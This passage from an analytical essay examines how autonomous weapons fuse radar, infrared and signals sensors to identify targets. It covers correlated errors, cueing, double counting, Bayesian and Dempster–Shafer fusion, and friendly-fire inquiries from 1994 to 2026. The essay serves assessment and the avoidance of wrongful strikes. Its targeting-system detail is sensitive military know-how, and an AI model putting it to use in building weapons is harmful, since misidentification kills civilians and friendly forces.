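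The point about different types of error is more useful for judging a weapon. If fog makes one sensor miss a bus and another mistake it for a launcher, the AND rule will not report a target. However, the type of error depends on more than physics. Lenhard and colleagues ran several detectors on the same thermal images. One missed 53.7% of the drones, and 3.0% of its detections were false. Another missed only 41.9%, but 36.7% of its detections were false. The researchers link this difference to how each detector trades off misses against false detections. Lowering the thresholds to find more targets in fog may therefore turn misses into misidentifications, and two sensors that used to err differently may begin to err in the same way.

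Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that heavy fog is less dangerous than it seems, because the affected subsystems will make the car drive slowly. A weapon could similarly withhold its report when conditions are poor. But it must first detect that they are poor, which is difficult when the image is clear but the viewing angle is unusual or the background is misleading.

Different inputs reduce error correlation. In the digit experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues, different views brought the average below 0.3. Sensors that rely on different physics may well do better. But to keep c down to 2 in the Mobileye example, the correlation would have to be about 0.00001.

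### Faults inside the system

Some shared errors originate in the equipment rather than in the scene. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, published in November 2026, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues sort the faults of cameras, lidars and radars on cars into five categories by origin:

| Category | Origin | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Wear or damage in the sensor | Dead pixels, or a weakened radar amplifier |
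| Environmental | Conditions outside the sensor | Rain, dust, or dirt on a protective cover |
| Calibration | Wrong alignment or correction values | A mounting that vibration has shifted |
| Software | Errors in the sensor's built-in programs | Frozen or delayed images |
| Synergistic | Several causes acting together | A cracked lens that lets in moisture |

A second sensor is a good defence against most hardware faults, since a dead pixel in a camera does not affect a radar. It also helps when the environment disables only one sensor. Possenti and his co-authors argue that redundancy can fail for the other three categories.

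Calibration faults shift the sensors' measurements relative to each other, while each sensor still appears to work normally. Suppose vibration turns a radar by one degree relative to an infrared imager. At two kilometres, their measurements of the same vehicle will be about 35 metres apart. In a row of parked vehicles, the system may then combine the radar echo from a launcher with the heat image of a bus beside it. Giving more weight to the better sensor does not help, because both measurements are good and only their relative position is wrong. Slow drift is especially hard to notice, since the system keeps working as the error grows.

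A software fault may freeze an image, which can be sharp but out of date. The researchers released programs for simulating faults, which delay camera images by up to 0.8 seconds and radar images by up to 2 seconds. A truck travelling at 15 metres per second moves 12 metres in 0.8 seconds and 30 metres in 2 seconds, which is far enough for the system to match it with the wrong vehicle in traffic.

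Combined faults are harder to diagnose because their symptoms can resemble ordinary clutter. For example, heat may slightly deform a radar's housing and bend its beam, so that nearby walls produce false echoes that move as the temperature changes. A monitor designed to detect one fault at a time may miss this. Possenti and colleagues derived their combined faults by pairing single ones, and they have not calibrated the simulated severities against real damaged sensors. Their taxonomy is a good checklist of ways redundancy can fail, but it gives no estimate of how often each occurs.

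They recommend monitors that check the sensors' alignment with each other and the timing and order of the images. An assessor should ask for evidence of both checks, because each sensor can pass its own self-test while the sensors are misaligned.

### One platform, clock and power supply

Sensors on one aircraft depend on some of the same equipment even when no sensor steers another. Strong vibration can blur a camera image and also spoil a SAR image, because forming one requires precise knowledge of the aircraft's path. A drop in power may switch off every sensor at once, which causes misses but is easy to notice and does not produce a false agreement.

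A navigation error is more misleading. The system uses the aircraft's own position to place each detection on a map. If that position is wrong by 100 metres, the radar and infrared detections both move by the same 100 metres and still coincide, but at the wrong location. This matters if the system uses location as evidence, for instance by comparing a detection with known launcher sites or a list of protected buildings.

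A clock error common to all the sensors has a similar effect on moving vehicles. The sensors' measurements remain consistent with each other, but the system attaches the wrong time to all of them. A third sensor that uses the same clock and navigation data would have the same error, so it would not expose the mistake. Detecting the error requires an outside reference, such as a second navigation source or a landmark whose position is known.

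### Vehicle type, owner and use

Sensors can also agree correctly on what an object is without establishing whether it is a target. Ratches and colleagues describe four levels of recognition that the US Army used. Detection separates an object from its background. Classification establishes whether the object is tracked or wheeled, and recognition whether a tracked vehicle is a tank, a troop carrier or a self-propelled gun. Identification, the most exact level, distinguishes a Ford from a Chevrolet but does not establish who owns the vehicle.

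Suppose an area contains 200 trucks of a model that both armies and civilian firms buy, and 40 of them belong to the army. If a camera and an infrared imager correctly identify the model of one of these trucks, the probability that it is military is 20%. If a radar then confirms the model, the probability is still 20%, because the truck's metal, engine and outline produce much the same measurements whoever owns it. More sensors, or more accurate ones, will not change this if they measure only properties that military and civilian trucks share.

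Military equipment raises the same difficulty. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, and each has captured vehicles from the other. If a classifier labels one of these tanks "T-72", a test that scores only vehicle type will count the answer as correct even when the tank is friendly.

An image may contain other clues, such as markings, a mounted weapon, a visible load or other military vehicles nearby. Each clue can mislead; captured equipment, for example, may still carry its previous owner's markings. How a vehicle is being used is even harder to establish, because its use can change while the vehicle stays the same. An army truck may be carrying wounded people, or a civilian truck ammunition. The law of armed conflict protects medical transport, while a civilian vehicle used to supply troops may become a lawful target, so correctly identifying a vehicle's type does not settle whether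 attacking it is lawful.

### Matching an emission to its source

A signals sensor can supply more direct evidence of who owns an object and how it is being used. A transmission may show that a radar is tracking an aircraft, or that a radio belongs to a military network. Some vehicles and aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded challenge from their own side. A valid reply is good evidence that the object is friendly, but the lack of one proves little, because the transponder may be broken or switched off and most civilian vehicles have none. Transmissions can also mislead, because captured transmitters emit the same signals as before and many armed forces use commercial radios.

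The system must first match the emission to the right object. A single receiver usually measures the direction of a signal much better than its distance. At 20 kilometres, an error of one degree either way gives a strip about 700 metres wide, and the source could be anywhere along it. Bearings taken from several places narrow the area if the source stays still and keeps transmitting. In a town or on a busy road, that area may still contain dozens of vehicles.

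The example of the 200 trucks shows how much it matters to match each signal to the right truck. Suppose half of the 40 army trucks are transmitting on a military radio, and the system wrongly matches such a signal to 1% of the 160 civilian trucks. About 22 trucks then appear to be transmitting, and 93% of them are military, so the signal is strong evidence that a truck is military. If the system makes this mistake with 10% of the civilian trucks, because they are parked close to army vehicles, 36 trucks appear to be transmitting and only 56% of them are military.

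The receiver identified the radio correctly in both cases. A supplier's figure for how accurately the receiver recognises emitters therefore doesn't measure how often the system assigns a signal to the wrong vehicle in traffic as dense as the weapon will meet, which is the error that matters most here. Silence is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because with the 1% matching error, 11% of the trucks that appear silent belong to the army.

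## Tracing how one sensor directs the others

In a weapon with several sensors, a wide-area sensor such as a radar usually sweeps the whole area and marks suspicious objects. The system then points a narrow-field sensor, such as an infrared imager, at each marked spot, and a classifier examines a small image cropped around it. Engineers call this cueing. If both sensors report a launcher, the infrared imager was looking at that object only because the radar had already marked it.

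### Search time and field of view

The main reason for cueing is to save time. Suppose a drone must search a square of 10 by 10 kilometres, and its infrared imager shows enough detail only when its frame covers a patch 200 metres wide. The square contains 2,500 such patches. At two seconds each, the search takes 83 minutes, and in that time a truck driving at 15 metres per second could cross the square seven times. If a radar supplies 120 cues, the imager can check them all in four minutes.

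Searching the whole square with infrared in those four minutes would take about 21 imagers. The classifier would have to process 2,500 images instead of 120, on a computer small enough for the drone to carry and power. A wider lens costs less but spreads the same pixels over more ground. If it covered 25 times the area, one imager could finish in under four minutes, but a truck that had been 70 pixels long would be only 14, which may be too few to tell whether it carries a launcher.

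*Multi-Sensor Multi-Target Data Fusion, Tracking and Identification Techniques* (Liang, Butler and colleagues, 1996), a NATO volume, describes an infrared detector that alerts a radar to a possible target. Besides giving a location, a cue from one sensor can set the other's detection threshold, gain and filters, or narrow the hypotheses the system tests. The purpose is to find faint targets that neither sensor alone could separate from the background.

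In this scheme, the exchange happens before either sensor has declared a detection. Every pixel remains a candidate, so an object that is faint to one sensor is still examined with the other. As with feature-level fusion, though, the result is a single detection, with no second report to confirm it.

### Selection, expectation and blindness

Cueing affects the evidential value of a confirmation in three separate ways, which a hypothetical example can quantify. Suppose the search area contains 20 launchers, which are the targets, and 10,000 non-targets, such as buses, tractors and ordinary trucks. The radar correctly cues 18 of the launchers and wrongly cues 1% of the non-targets, or 100 objects. The infrared classifier also errs on 1% of a representative sample of non-targets.

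The infrared classifier's 1% error rate applies to ordinary objects, and the radar has filtered out nearly all of those. The 100 false cues that remain are the objects that most resemble launchers on radar, and some of them will also have a launcher's size and outline in infrared, so this selection can raise the infrared error rate. If the classifier accepts 10% of them, it confirms ten, whereas multiplying the two sensors' error rates would predict only one.

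This dependence would exist without cueing. If the infrared imager had searched the whole area without cues, it would have misclassified the same ten objects, and an AND rule would have passed all ten. The error correlation in the joint failure formula is about 0.09 in both cases. Cueing exposes the dependence because the imager's ordinary error rate does not apply to the objects it is cued to examine.

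Expectation, by contrast, adds new errors. Suppose the infrared classifier gives a bus a score of 0.6 for "bus" and 0.3 for "launcher". If the system takes the highest score, it reports a bus. But if the radar has passed on the label "launcher", the system may check only whether the launcher score exceeds a threshold. If the cue has also lowered that threshold to 0.25, the system reports a launcher. Suppose these changes raise the share of false cues that the infrared classifier accepts from 10% to 25%. Of every 100 false cues, it then confirms 25, and 15 of those errors occur only because of what the radar passed on.

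| Infrared's treatment of cued objects | False confirmations | True confirmations | Share of confirmations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1% error rate | 1 | 16 | 94% |
| Accepts 10% of false cues | 10 | 16 | 62% |
| Accepts 25%, with a lowered threshold | 25 | 17 | 40% |

The lowered threshold lets the system detect one more launcher, and lowering it can be a sensible use of the radar's evidence. But it is a mistake to then count the radar's report as a separate vote alongside the infrared result, because the system would be using the same evidence twice, much as it does when one report arrives several times over data links.

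In the third effect, blindness, the infrared imager is never pointed at the two launchers that the radar missed, however plainly they would have shown up. A cued chain is therefore an AND rule, whatever its supplier calls it, because the system reports an object only if it passes both sensors. The supplier can't claim that the second sensor makes up for the first one's misses. Some fusion networks for cars have a similar restriction in software, since they keep only the radar points that match a camera detection.

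Cropping causes a smaller kind of blindness, because a tight crop removes clues such as other military vehicles nearby.

### Three official investigations of friendly fire

Three official investigations of friendly fire show how several means of identification can fail on the same aircraft, although people made the final decision in each case and only one case depended on an automatic classification. All three involved the coded transponder check described earlier, which armed forces call Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989), aircraft had for years been expected to prove themselves friendly, and operators would almost certainly treat one that failed to do so as hostile. A broken transponder would therefore count as evidence that a friendly aircraft was hostile.

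The account of the 1994 loss of two Black Hawk helicopters comes from *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the loss of a Tornado to a US Patriot missile in 2003. In December 2025, the US Navy published a heavily redacted version of its investigation of a 2024 shootdown by the cruiser USS Gettysburg. The table lists the sources of identification in each case.

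| Source | Black Hawks, 1994 | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18s, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Slow contacts of unknown ownership | Flight path fitted broad missile criteria | Reduced coverage on the cruiser, faults on the radar aircraft overhead |
| IFF | No steady reply at the fighters, friendly replies at the control aircraft | No reply in one mode, no codes loaded for another | Intermittent faults on the cruiser |
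| Sight | One brief pass by each pilot | None reported | None reported |
| Wider air picture | Controllers knew of the helicopters but did not tell the pilots | Only a radio relay to headquarters | Repeated losses of the data link |
| Plans and routes | No flight times for the helicopters | Return route took no account of Patriot positions | Air-defence briefing did not reach every unit |

### The Black Hawks over Iraq

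On 14 April 1994, two US F-15 fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had found two slow contacts on radar and challenged them by IFF without getting a consistent reply. They twice reported the contacts to the crew of an AWACS, a radar surveillance aircraft with controllers aboard. Each pilot then made one pass to identify the helicopters by eye. The leader looked for three or four seconds and identified them as Iraqi Hinds. The wingman looked for two or three seconds. The accident board thought it unlikely that either pilot could have seen the markings at that speed, height and distance.

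The visual pass was a cued second look, made only because radar and IFF had not identified the helicopters. The leader also went into it expecting them to be Iraqi because of where they were flying, though he admitted that they might have belonged to Syria or Iran. He told GAO that he had seen no Iraqi flag. On the day of the shootdown, he reported that his first challenge in the encrypted IFF mode had produced a friendly reply. Nine days later he testified that the reply had lasted only a second, and he attributed it to an equipment anomaly.

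He then asked his wingman to confirm that the helicopters were Hinds, and the wingman answered "Tally two". The board concluded that the leader could reasonably take this as a second identification, but the wingman said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. In ATR terms, the leader had classified the helicopters and the wingman had only detected them.

There was good evidence against the identification. The AWACS was receiving friendly IFF replies from the helicopters while the fighters were receiving none, but nobody compared the two results in time. The board's president blamed the missing replies on a wrong code in the helicopters' transponders. GAO rejected that explanation because the fighters' equipment, with the settings their pilots described, should have displayed a reply whatever the code. Later Air Force analysis could not establish why it didn't.

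The pilots' haste also left no time for anyone to notice the conflict. Standing orders required them to report an unidentified aircraft to a commander aboard the AWACS, who had the authority to stop them, but they did not contact him. He knew about the intercept but testified that he had no idea they would act so quickly. Officials of the operation saw no need for haste, and some suspected that rivalry with F-16 pilots had encouraged it.

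### The Tornado over Kuwait

The 2003 case most closely resembles ATR. On 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a US Army Patriot battery shot it down, killing both crew members. The Patriot computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, and displayed it as flying straight at the battery.

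The computer's criteria combined flight profile with other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. An ordinary descent met the flight-profile criterion and a faulty transponder met the IFF one, although the two looked like separate signs of a missile. The criteria were also very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an Australian Army analysis, concludes that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them.

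The Ministry of Defence concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the crew no warning. A missing IFF reply is far from proof that an object is hostile. In a hypothetical example, if friendly aircraft fly past a battery 1,000 times, IFF fails on 1% of those flights, and two enemy missiles arrive in the same period, 10 of the 12 objects that do not reply are friendly.

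The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, and its absence weakened two other checks. The crew lacked a full picture of the surrounding airspace, and the inquiry thought it might also have been harder to obtain the codes for the unencrypted IFF mode. Those codes might not have saved the aircraft, because the two IFF modes were not necessarily independent safeguards. Both used one transponder, and a power failure could silence them together.

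The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. They followed the rules of engagement. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their approval added little independent evidence, because most of what they knew about the aircraft came from the system that had misclassified it.

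### The F/A-18s over the Red Sea

Early on 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg was helping defend the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against missiles and drones fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. The cruiser's crew mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected, and the other narrowly missed the second jet. The crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

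TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation's list of IFF faults, which included stale data and a failure to match IFF returns with the network ships use to share sensor data. The crew had also reduced the ship's own radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shots. According to Business Insider, the Navy had found "significant degradation" early in the deployment in the system that lets the cruiser work with other units. This affected tracking, identification and weapons coordination, so all three had a common weak point.

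Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the two jets were tagged "unknown" rather than "friendly", and that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The investigation blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16, the military data link between ships and aircraft, were working. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a shift change had brought in operators who did not know about the IFF malfunction. They took a missing IFF reply as evidence about the aircraft, when it was the result of a fault in their own equipment.

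The Navy concluded that faulty equipment did not fully explain the shootdown. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes its finding that watchstanders across the carrier's group had enough information and time to prevent it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", which means colleagues challenging a doubtful decision. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". After the first report of friendly fire, almost five minutes passed without an order to cease fire.

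The investigators' point about available information affects how an assessor should count confirmations. Some sources indicated friendly aircraft, as they had in 1994, but their evidence did not change the decision. An assessor therefore has to check how the system handles a conflict between one source and the others, as well as how many sources it has.

The fault also extended beyond one ship. A Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF problem existed "across the board". Since the incident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system that many of its warships share. Another Aegis ship might not have provided an independent check.

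### Later losses and uneventful missions

Two friendly-fire cases in 2026 can't yet be analysed in the same way. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) attributes the loss of three US fighters in March to Kuwaiti air defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that the shots may have come from a Kuwaiti fighter. Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* notes that neither government had publicly confirmed the weapon or platform.

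On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 crashed in the Middle East after its pilot ejected. Phillips (2026), in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, quotes the military as blaming "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. The Daily News' *'Incorrect targeting' cited in US jet crash* (2026) reports that the loss followed drone and missile threats to commercial shipping. Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) calls the incident friendly fire. These early accounts do not establish which sources of identification failed, or why.

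All these cases are known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often cross-checking fails. Before the Black Hawk shootdown, the operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident, and nobody counted how often in that time a second look corrected a first impression. The cases also can't show that fewer sources of identification would have been safer, or that cueing raised the error rate.

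They also make an individual mistake look more decisive than it may have been. One official counted over 130 mistakes in the 1994 shootdown, but some were routine. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they regularly used the same wrong IFF code inside the zone without being shot down.

A list of shootdowns can also miss identification errors that the aircraft survives. In February 2024, according to Business Insider, a German warship mistakenly targeted a US drone over the Red Sea, and the missiles failed to reach it only because of a radar malfunction. The three investigations do establish that means of identification built on different principles can fail on the same aircraft, and that one result can change how people or computers interpret the next.

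### Blind second looks and uncued search

The most direct way to remove the effect of expectation is a blind second look, in which the infrared classifier receives a location from the radar but no label, and keeps its ordinary threshold. In the invented case, this removes 15 of the 25 false confirmations but also loses one of the 17 launchers found. The other ten false confirmations remain because they come from objects that cause errors in both sensors. Reducing those requires better classifiers or a sensor that is error-prone on different objects.

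People are harder to blind than software, because an analyst who receives only suspicious locations knows that each one is suspicious, even without a label. Mixing in random locations weakens that expectation. Adding 30 random locations to the 120 cues in the earlier search would take another minute.

Withholding the label also makes the second classifier, or the second person, name the object from the full range of possibilities instead of confirming a suggestion. If the F-15 leader had asked his wingman what he saw, rather than whether the helicopters were Hinds, "Tally two" would have been an obviously incomplete answer. Withholding the label also leads to more conflicting answers, which take more time to resolve. A crew with a minute to decide may not have that time, and a ship that waits can be hit by a real missile. A lowered threshold is still reasonable for choosing what to examine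 again, provided nobody counts the result as independent confirmation.

Blinding the second stage does not help if an earlier source has failed unnoticed. After the Tornado's loss, the senior RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with a controlling authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. After the Black Hawk shootdown, commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily schedule and had crews paint white recognition stripes on the rotor blades. Such measures add evidence or keep a failed source from being taken as a sign of a hostile aircraft. They also take preparation time, and a crew that disregards IFF silence whenever the equipment is suspect may hold fire against a real threat.

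Occasional uncued search can find targets that the directing sensor misses, but it is slow. If the infrared imager in the earlier example spends 5% of its time on places the radar has not marked, covering the whole square takes about 28 hours. Checking 125 of the 2,500 patches at random gives only about a 10% chance of covering at least one of two launchers that the radar missed. Uncued search is therefore unlikely to help on a single mission, though over many missions it can show what kinds of object the radar tends to miss.

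Testers can measure the effect of a cue more easily in trials than on missions. They can record the whole area with both sensors and, without a mission's time limits, run the infrared classifier afterwards on every object, cued or not. They can then run it again on the cued objects with the radar's label and the altered threshold. Any extra agreement with the radar in the second run comes from the cue, so an assessor should not count it as confirmation.

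## Examining how the fusion algorithm combines the evidence

Even when neither sensor has influenced the other, the fusion algorithm must estimate the probability that an object is a launcher given that both sensors have reported one. If the algorithm uses a wrong assumption about how the two reports are related, the estimate can be far too high even though both sensors work as specified.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

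Bayes' theorem is the standard tool for combining separate classifications. The calculation starts from the prior odds, which express how common launchers are among the objects in the area, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each report. This ratio is the rate at which a sensor gives that report for launchers, divided by the rate at which it gives the same report for everything else.

Suppose an area has one launcher for every 100 other vehicles, and a radar classifier reports "launcher" for 80% of launchers and 4% of other vehicles. A "launcher" report has a likelihood ratio of 20, so it raises the odds from 1:100 to 20:100, a probability of about 17%. If an infrared classifier with the same rates also reports a launcher, multiplying by 20 again raises the odds to 400:100, a probability of 80%.

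The second multiplication is valid only if the two sensors are conditionally independent, meaning that once the object's true identity is known, one sensor's output gives no information about the other's. If they are not, the second ratio has to be calculated from objects that the radar has already reported as launchers. It is the rate at which the infrared sensor also reports a launcher when the radar is right, divided by the rate at which it does so when the radar is wrong. If the infrared report always repeats the radar's, both rates are 100%, the ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 17%.

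The joint failure formula gives the cases in between. The table's figures hold if only the false reports are correlated and the sensors detect real launchers independently.

| Relationship between the reports | Second likelihood ratio | Probability of a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | 80% |
| False reports correlated at 0.1 | 5.9 | 54% |
| False reports correlated at 0.5 | 1.5 | 24% |
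| Second report repeats the first | 1 | 17% |

An algorithm that assumes independence will output 80% in all four cases. If a commander considers striking a non-target three times as bad as missing a launcher, striking only when the probability exceeds 75% minimizes the expected loss. The weapon would then strike in all four cases, although a strike is justified only in the first.

Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, applied the method to aircraft. His example combines an IFF challenge, a sensor that recognises aircraft types, a visual sighting and a report from a data network, all with invented performance figures. If the IFF challenge gets no reply and the other three sources indicate a hostile aircraft, the likelihood ratios are 2.25, 6, 5 and 4, which multiply to 270. If 99% of aircraft are friendly, the probability that this one is hostile is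 73%. If the network report only repeats the visual sighting, its factor of 4 is left out and the probability falls to 41%.

Ralston pointed out that the network might carry earlier sightings or electronic identifications, so its report could be correlated with a local sensor's. To keep the example simple, he then assumed the correlation was negligible.

His figures also count missing information as evidence. The lack of an identification from the network has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of "hostile", and the lack of an IFF reply has a ratio of 2.25, so together they multiply the odds by 6.75. The correct factor is 1 if a single fault in the ship's own equipment caused both, as could have happened on a ship in the Gettysburg's condition.

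### One report counted twice

A report can be repeated without anyone copying it deliberately. Suppose a drone's radar reports a launcher to a command post. The post publishes the launcher on the network without naming the source, and the drone treats this as a report from another source. If its software multiplies the odds by 20 again, the probability rises from 17% to 80%. After one more trip round the loop it is 99%, although only one sensor has ever observed the vehicle.

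Double counting occurs when a fusion system treats copies of one observation as independent evidence. A label that identifies the original observation lets a receiver discard copies. Discarding them is harder when a command post merges a drone's report with other evidence and sends back only the result, because the drone then has to remove its own contribution. This requires a record of what went into the result, and keeping that record takes up memory and bandwidth. A network without loops avoids the problem but has no alternative route when a link fails.

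A single sensor can also repeat an error. A bus that looks like a launcher in one infrared frame will probably look like one in the next, so treating three frames as independent reports produces the same 99%. In *An Investigation of the Effects of Correlation, Autocorrelation, and Sample Size*, Leap (2004) calls this correlation between successive observations autocorrelation. High levels of it generally made fusion less accurate in his simulations.

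Official guidance does little to prevent double counting. Mindrup (2005), in *An Investigation of the Effects of Correlation and Autocorrelation in Classifier Fusion*, notes that US Air Force doctrine called for fusion whenever possible but didn't specify how to do it. A single report that returns through a second data link could formally satisfy a requirement for more than one source. The 2009 edition of NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process*, since replaced by a newer one, had a chapter on fusion options for dependent sources, so an assessor can reasonably ask a supplier which option the system uses.

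### Position estimates with unknown correlation

Double counting also makes a system too confident about where an object is. If four independent reports each have a standard error of 20 metres, their average has a standard error of 10 metres. If the four are copies of one report, the standard error is still 20 metres, but an algorithm that assumes independence will calculate it as 10.

Reports from different kinds of sensor can also have related position errors. Saha (1994), in *Effect of cross-correlation on track-to-track fusion*, considered tracks from radar, infrared, emitter and IFF sensors. A track is a running estimate of an object's position and movement. The errors in these tracks are correlated because the object's unpredictable movements affect all of them. When a truck turns sharply, for example, each tracker briefly keeps predicting a straight path, so they all err in the same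 direction.

Covariance intersection is a method for combining estimates when nobody knows how strongly their errors are correlated. Each estimate has a covariance matrix, which records its uncertainty in every direction. Call the two matrices A and B, and the matrix of the combined estimate P. The two methods calculate P as follows:

Assuming independence: P⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + B⁻¹

Covariance intersection: P⁻¹ = w·A⁻¹ + (1 − w)·B⁻¹

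The inverse of a covariance matrix measures information. The formula for independent estimates adds the information from both. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average instead, with weights w and 1 − w between 0 and 1, so fusing an estimate with a copy of itself adds no information. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* calls a method conservative if the uncertainty it reports is never smaller than the real uncertainty, and covariance intersection is conservative even when the correlation between the estimates is unknown.

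Covariance intersection can still benefit from sensors that complement each other. Suppose two radars observe a truck from directions at right angles, and each is accurate to 10 metres along its line of sight and 100 metres across it. If their errors are independent, the combined error is about 10 metres in both directions. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives 14 metres, which is slightly more cautious but still much better than the 100 metres either radar has across its line of sight.

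The guarantee depends on each sensor's reported uncertainty being correct. If neither covariance matrix allows for a shared navigation error like the one described earlier, the combined estimate will be wrong by 100 metres, but its calculated error will still be 14 metres.

The same idea applies to class reports if the algorithm averages the logarithms of the likelihood ratios instead of adding them. Two reports that each have a ratio of 20 then count as one, and the probability stays at 17%. But it also stays at 17% when the reports are independent and 80% would be correct, so averaging leads to more missed launchers. Choosing between the two calculations requires separate evidence about the sensors.

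### Dempster–Shafer combination

Signals sensors often identify a radio that several types of vehicle carry. A Bayesian system has to divide the probability among those types, evenly if it has no further information. Dempster–Shafer theory instead lets a system assign a weight, called mass, to the whole set of types. Peri (2001), in *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion*, argues that this suits combat identification, because a database links each emitter to a set of possible platforms.

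For example, suppose a signals sensor assigns a mass of 0.8 to "launcher or command truck" and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. An infrared classifier assigns 0.7 to "launcher or bus", which have similar outlines, and leaves 0.3 uncommitted. The combination rule multiplies the masses in pairs and gives each product to whatever the two sets have in common. The launcher is the only vehicle in both sets, so it receives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Another 0.24 goes to "launcher or command truck" and 0.14 to "launcher or bus", and 0.06 stays uncommitted. The system's belief in a launcher is 0.56, although neither sensor assigned any mass to a launcher alone. The plausibility of a launcher, which counts all the mass that does not rule it out, is 1.

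Like the Bayesian method, Dempster–Shafer theory assumes that the sources are independent when it multiplies their masses, so it does not prevent double counting. If a report that assigns a mass of 0.8 to a launcher arrives twice, belief in the launcher rises to 0.96.

The rule can give strange results when sources conflict strongly. In an example adapted from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, a radar assigns 0.99 to "launcher" and 0.01 to "tractor", while an infrared imager assigns 0.99 to "bus" and 0.01 to "tractor". The rule discards the products for mismatched labels, which make up 99.99% of the total, and rescales the remainder to 1. The result is complete certainty that the vehicle is a tractor, even though each sensor assigned only 0.01 to that label.

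Bayes' theorem gives the same result if each sensor assigns zero probability to the other's choice, so the extreme inputs are as responsible for the result as the rule is. If each sensor leaves 5% of its mass uncommitted and assigns 94% to its first choice, the combined result is about 48% launcher, 48% bus and 1% tractor. That tie summarizes the evidence sensibly, but about 90% of the mass was still in conflict, and the operator will not see this if the system displays only the rescaled result.

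The conflict is useful information. The patent *Method and system for multi-sensor data fusion using a modified dempster-shafer theory* describes a system that combines infrared and radio-frequency sensors to distinguish targets from decoys. The system keeps the conflicting mass in a separate category. If the mass in that category exceeds 0.7 over many frames, the object may belong to none of the classes the system knows. An assessor should ask whether the fusion system under review records the conflict and what it does when the conflict is high.

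Peri compared both methods on simulated targets. Which method was more accurate depended on how he assigned the masses. With one assignment, the methods were equally accurate when the classifier's assumptions about the sensor data were right, and Dempster–Shafer was slightly more accurate when those assumptions were wrong. All the simulated samples were independent, so the comparison doesn't show how either method handles repeated evidence.

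### The Air Force Institute of Technology studies

Students at the US Air Force Institute of Technology tested how fusion methods perform on correlated data. Storm (2003), in *An Investigation of the Effects of Correlation in Sensor Fusion*, built the first version of their synthetic test and compared three fusion methods at several levels of correlation. She also compared training the fusion stage on a common dataset with training it on an independent one. The choice of dataset matters because classifiers usually perform better on examples they have already seen, so a fusion stage trained on those examples may give the classifiers too much weight.

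Leap extended the work by generating features for "friendly" and "hostile" objects from normal distributions, giving half the features to each of two classifiers, and setting the correlation between the two halves. He then combined the evidence using four methods. Two assumed independence and used the classifiers' friend-or-hostile decisions. The third, a neural network, used the probabilities the classifiers calculated. The fourth was a single network that received all the features directly.

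The two methods that assumed independence were the least sensitive to correlation. One of them hardly changed between a correlation of zero and 0.99. Even so, at least one of the neural networks outperformed them in every problem.

In Leap's simplest problem, the calculated misclassification rate rose until the correlation reached about 0.84 and then fell sharply. At 0.99 it was lower than with no correlation. This pattern follows from his parameters. Each classifier had two features, and the average difference between hostile and friendly objects was 0.95 standard deviations in the first classifier's features and 1.15 in the second's. For such data, the lowest achievable error rate peaks when the correlation equals the ratio of these two differences, 0.83, because the first classifier's features then add nothing to the second's.

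At still higher correlations, the two sets of features contain almost the same random noise, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of it and leaves the small difference between 1.15 and 0.95 easy to detect.

However, using a rule that subtracts requires knowing the correlation. The table gives misclassification rates for three simple rules that use all the features. These rates are calculated from Leap's distributions and are not his experimental results.

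| Actual correlation | Best possible rule | Likelihood ratios multiplied as if independent | Rule tuned to a correlation of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 15% | 44% |
| 0.83 | 21% | 22% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 22% | 32% |
| 0.99 | 11% | 23% | 11% |

The rule that assumes independence is never very far from its best performance, but it misses the benefit at a correlation of 0.99. The tuned rule gets that benefit, but its error rate almost triples if the correlation in the field is 0.9 instead. Sensors of different modalities are unlikely to contain nearly identical noise, so a designer should not count on this benefit.

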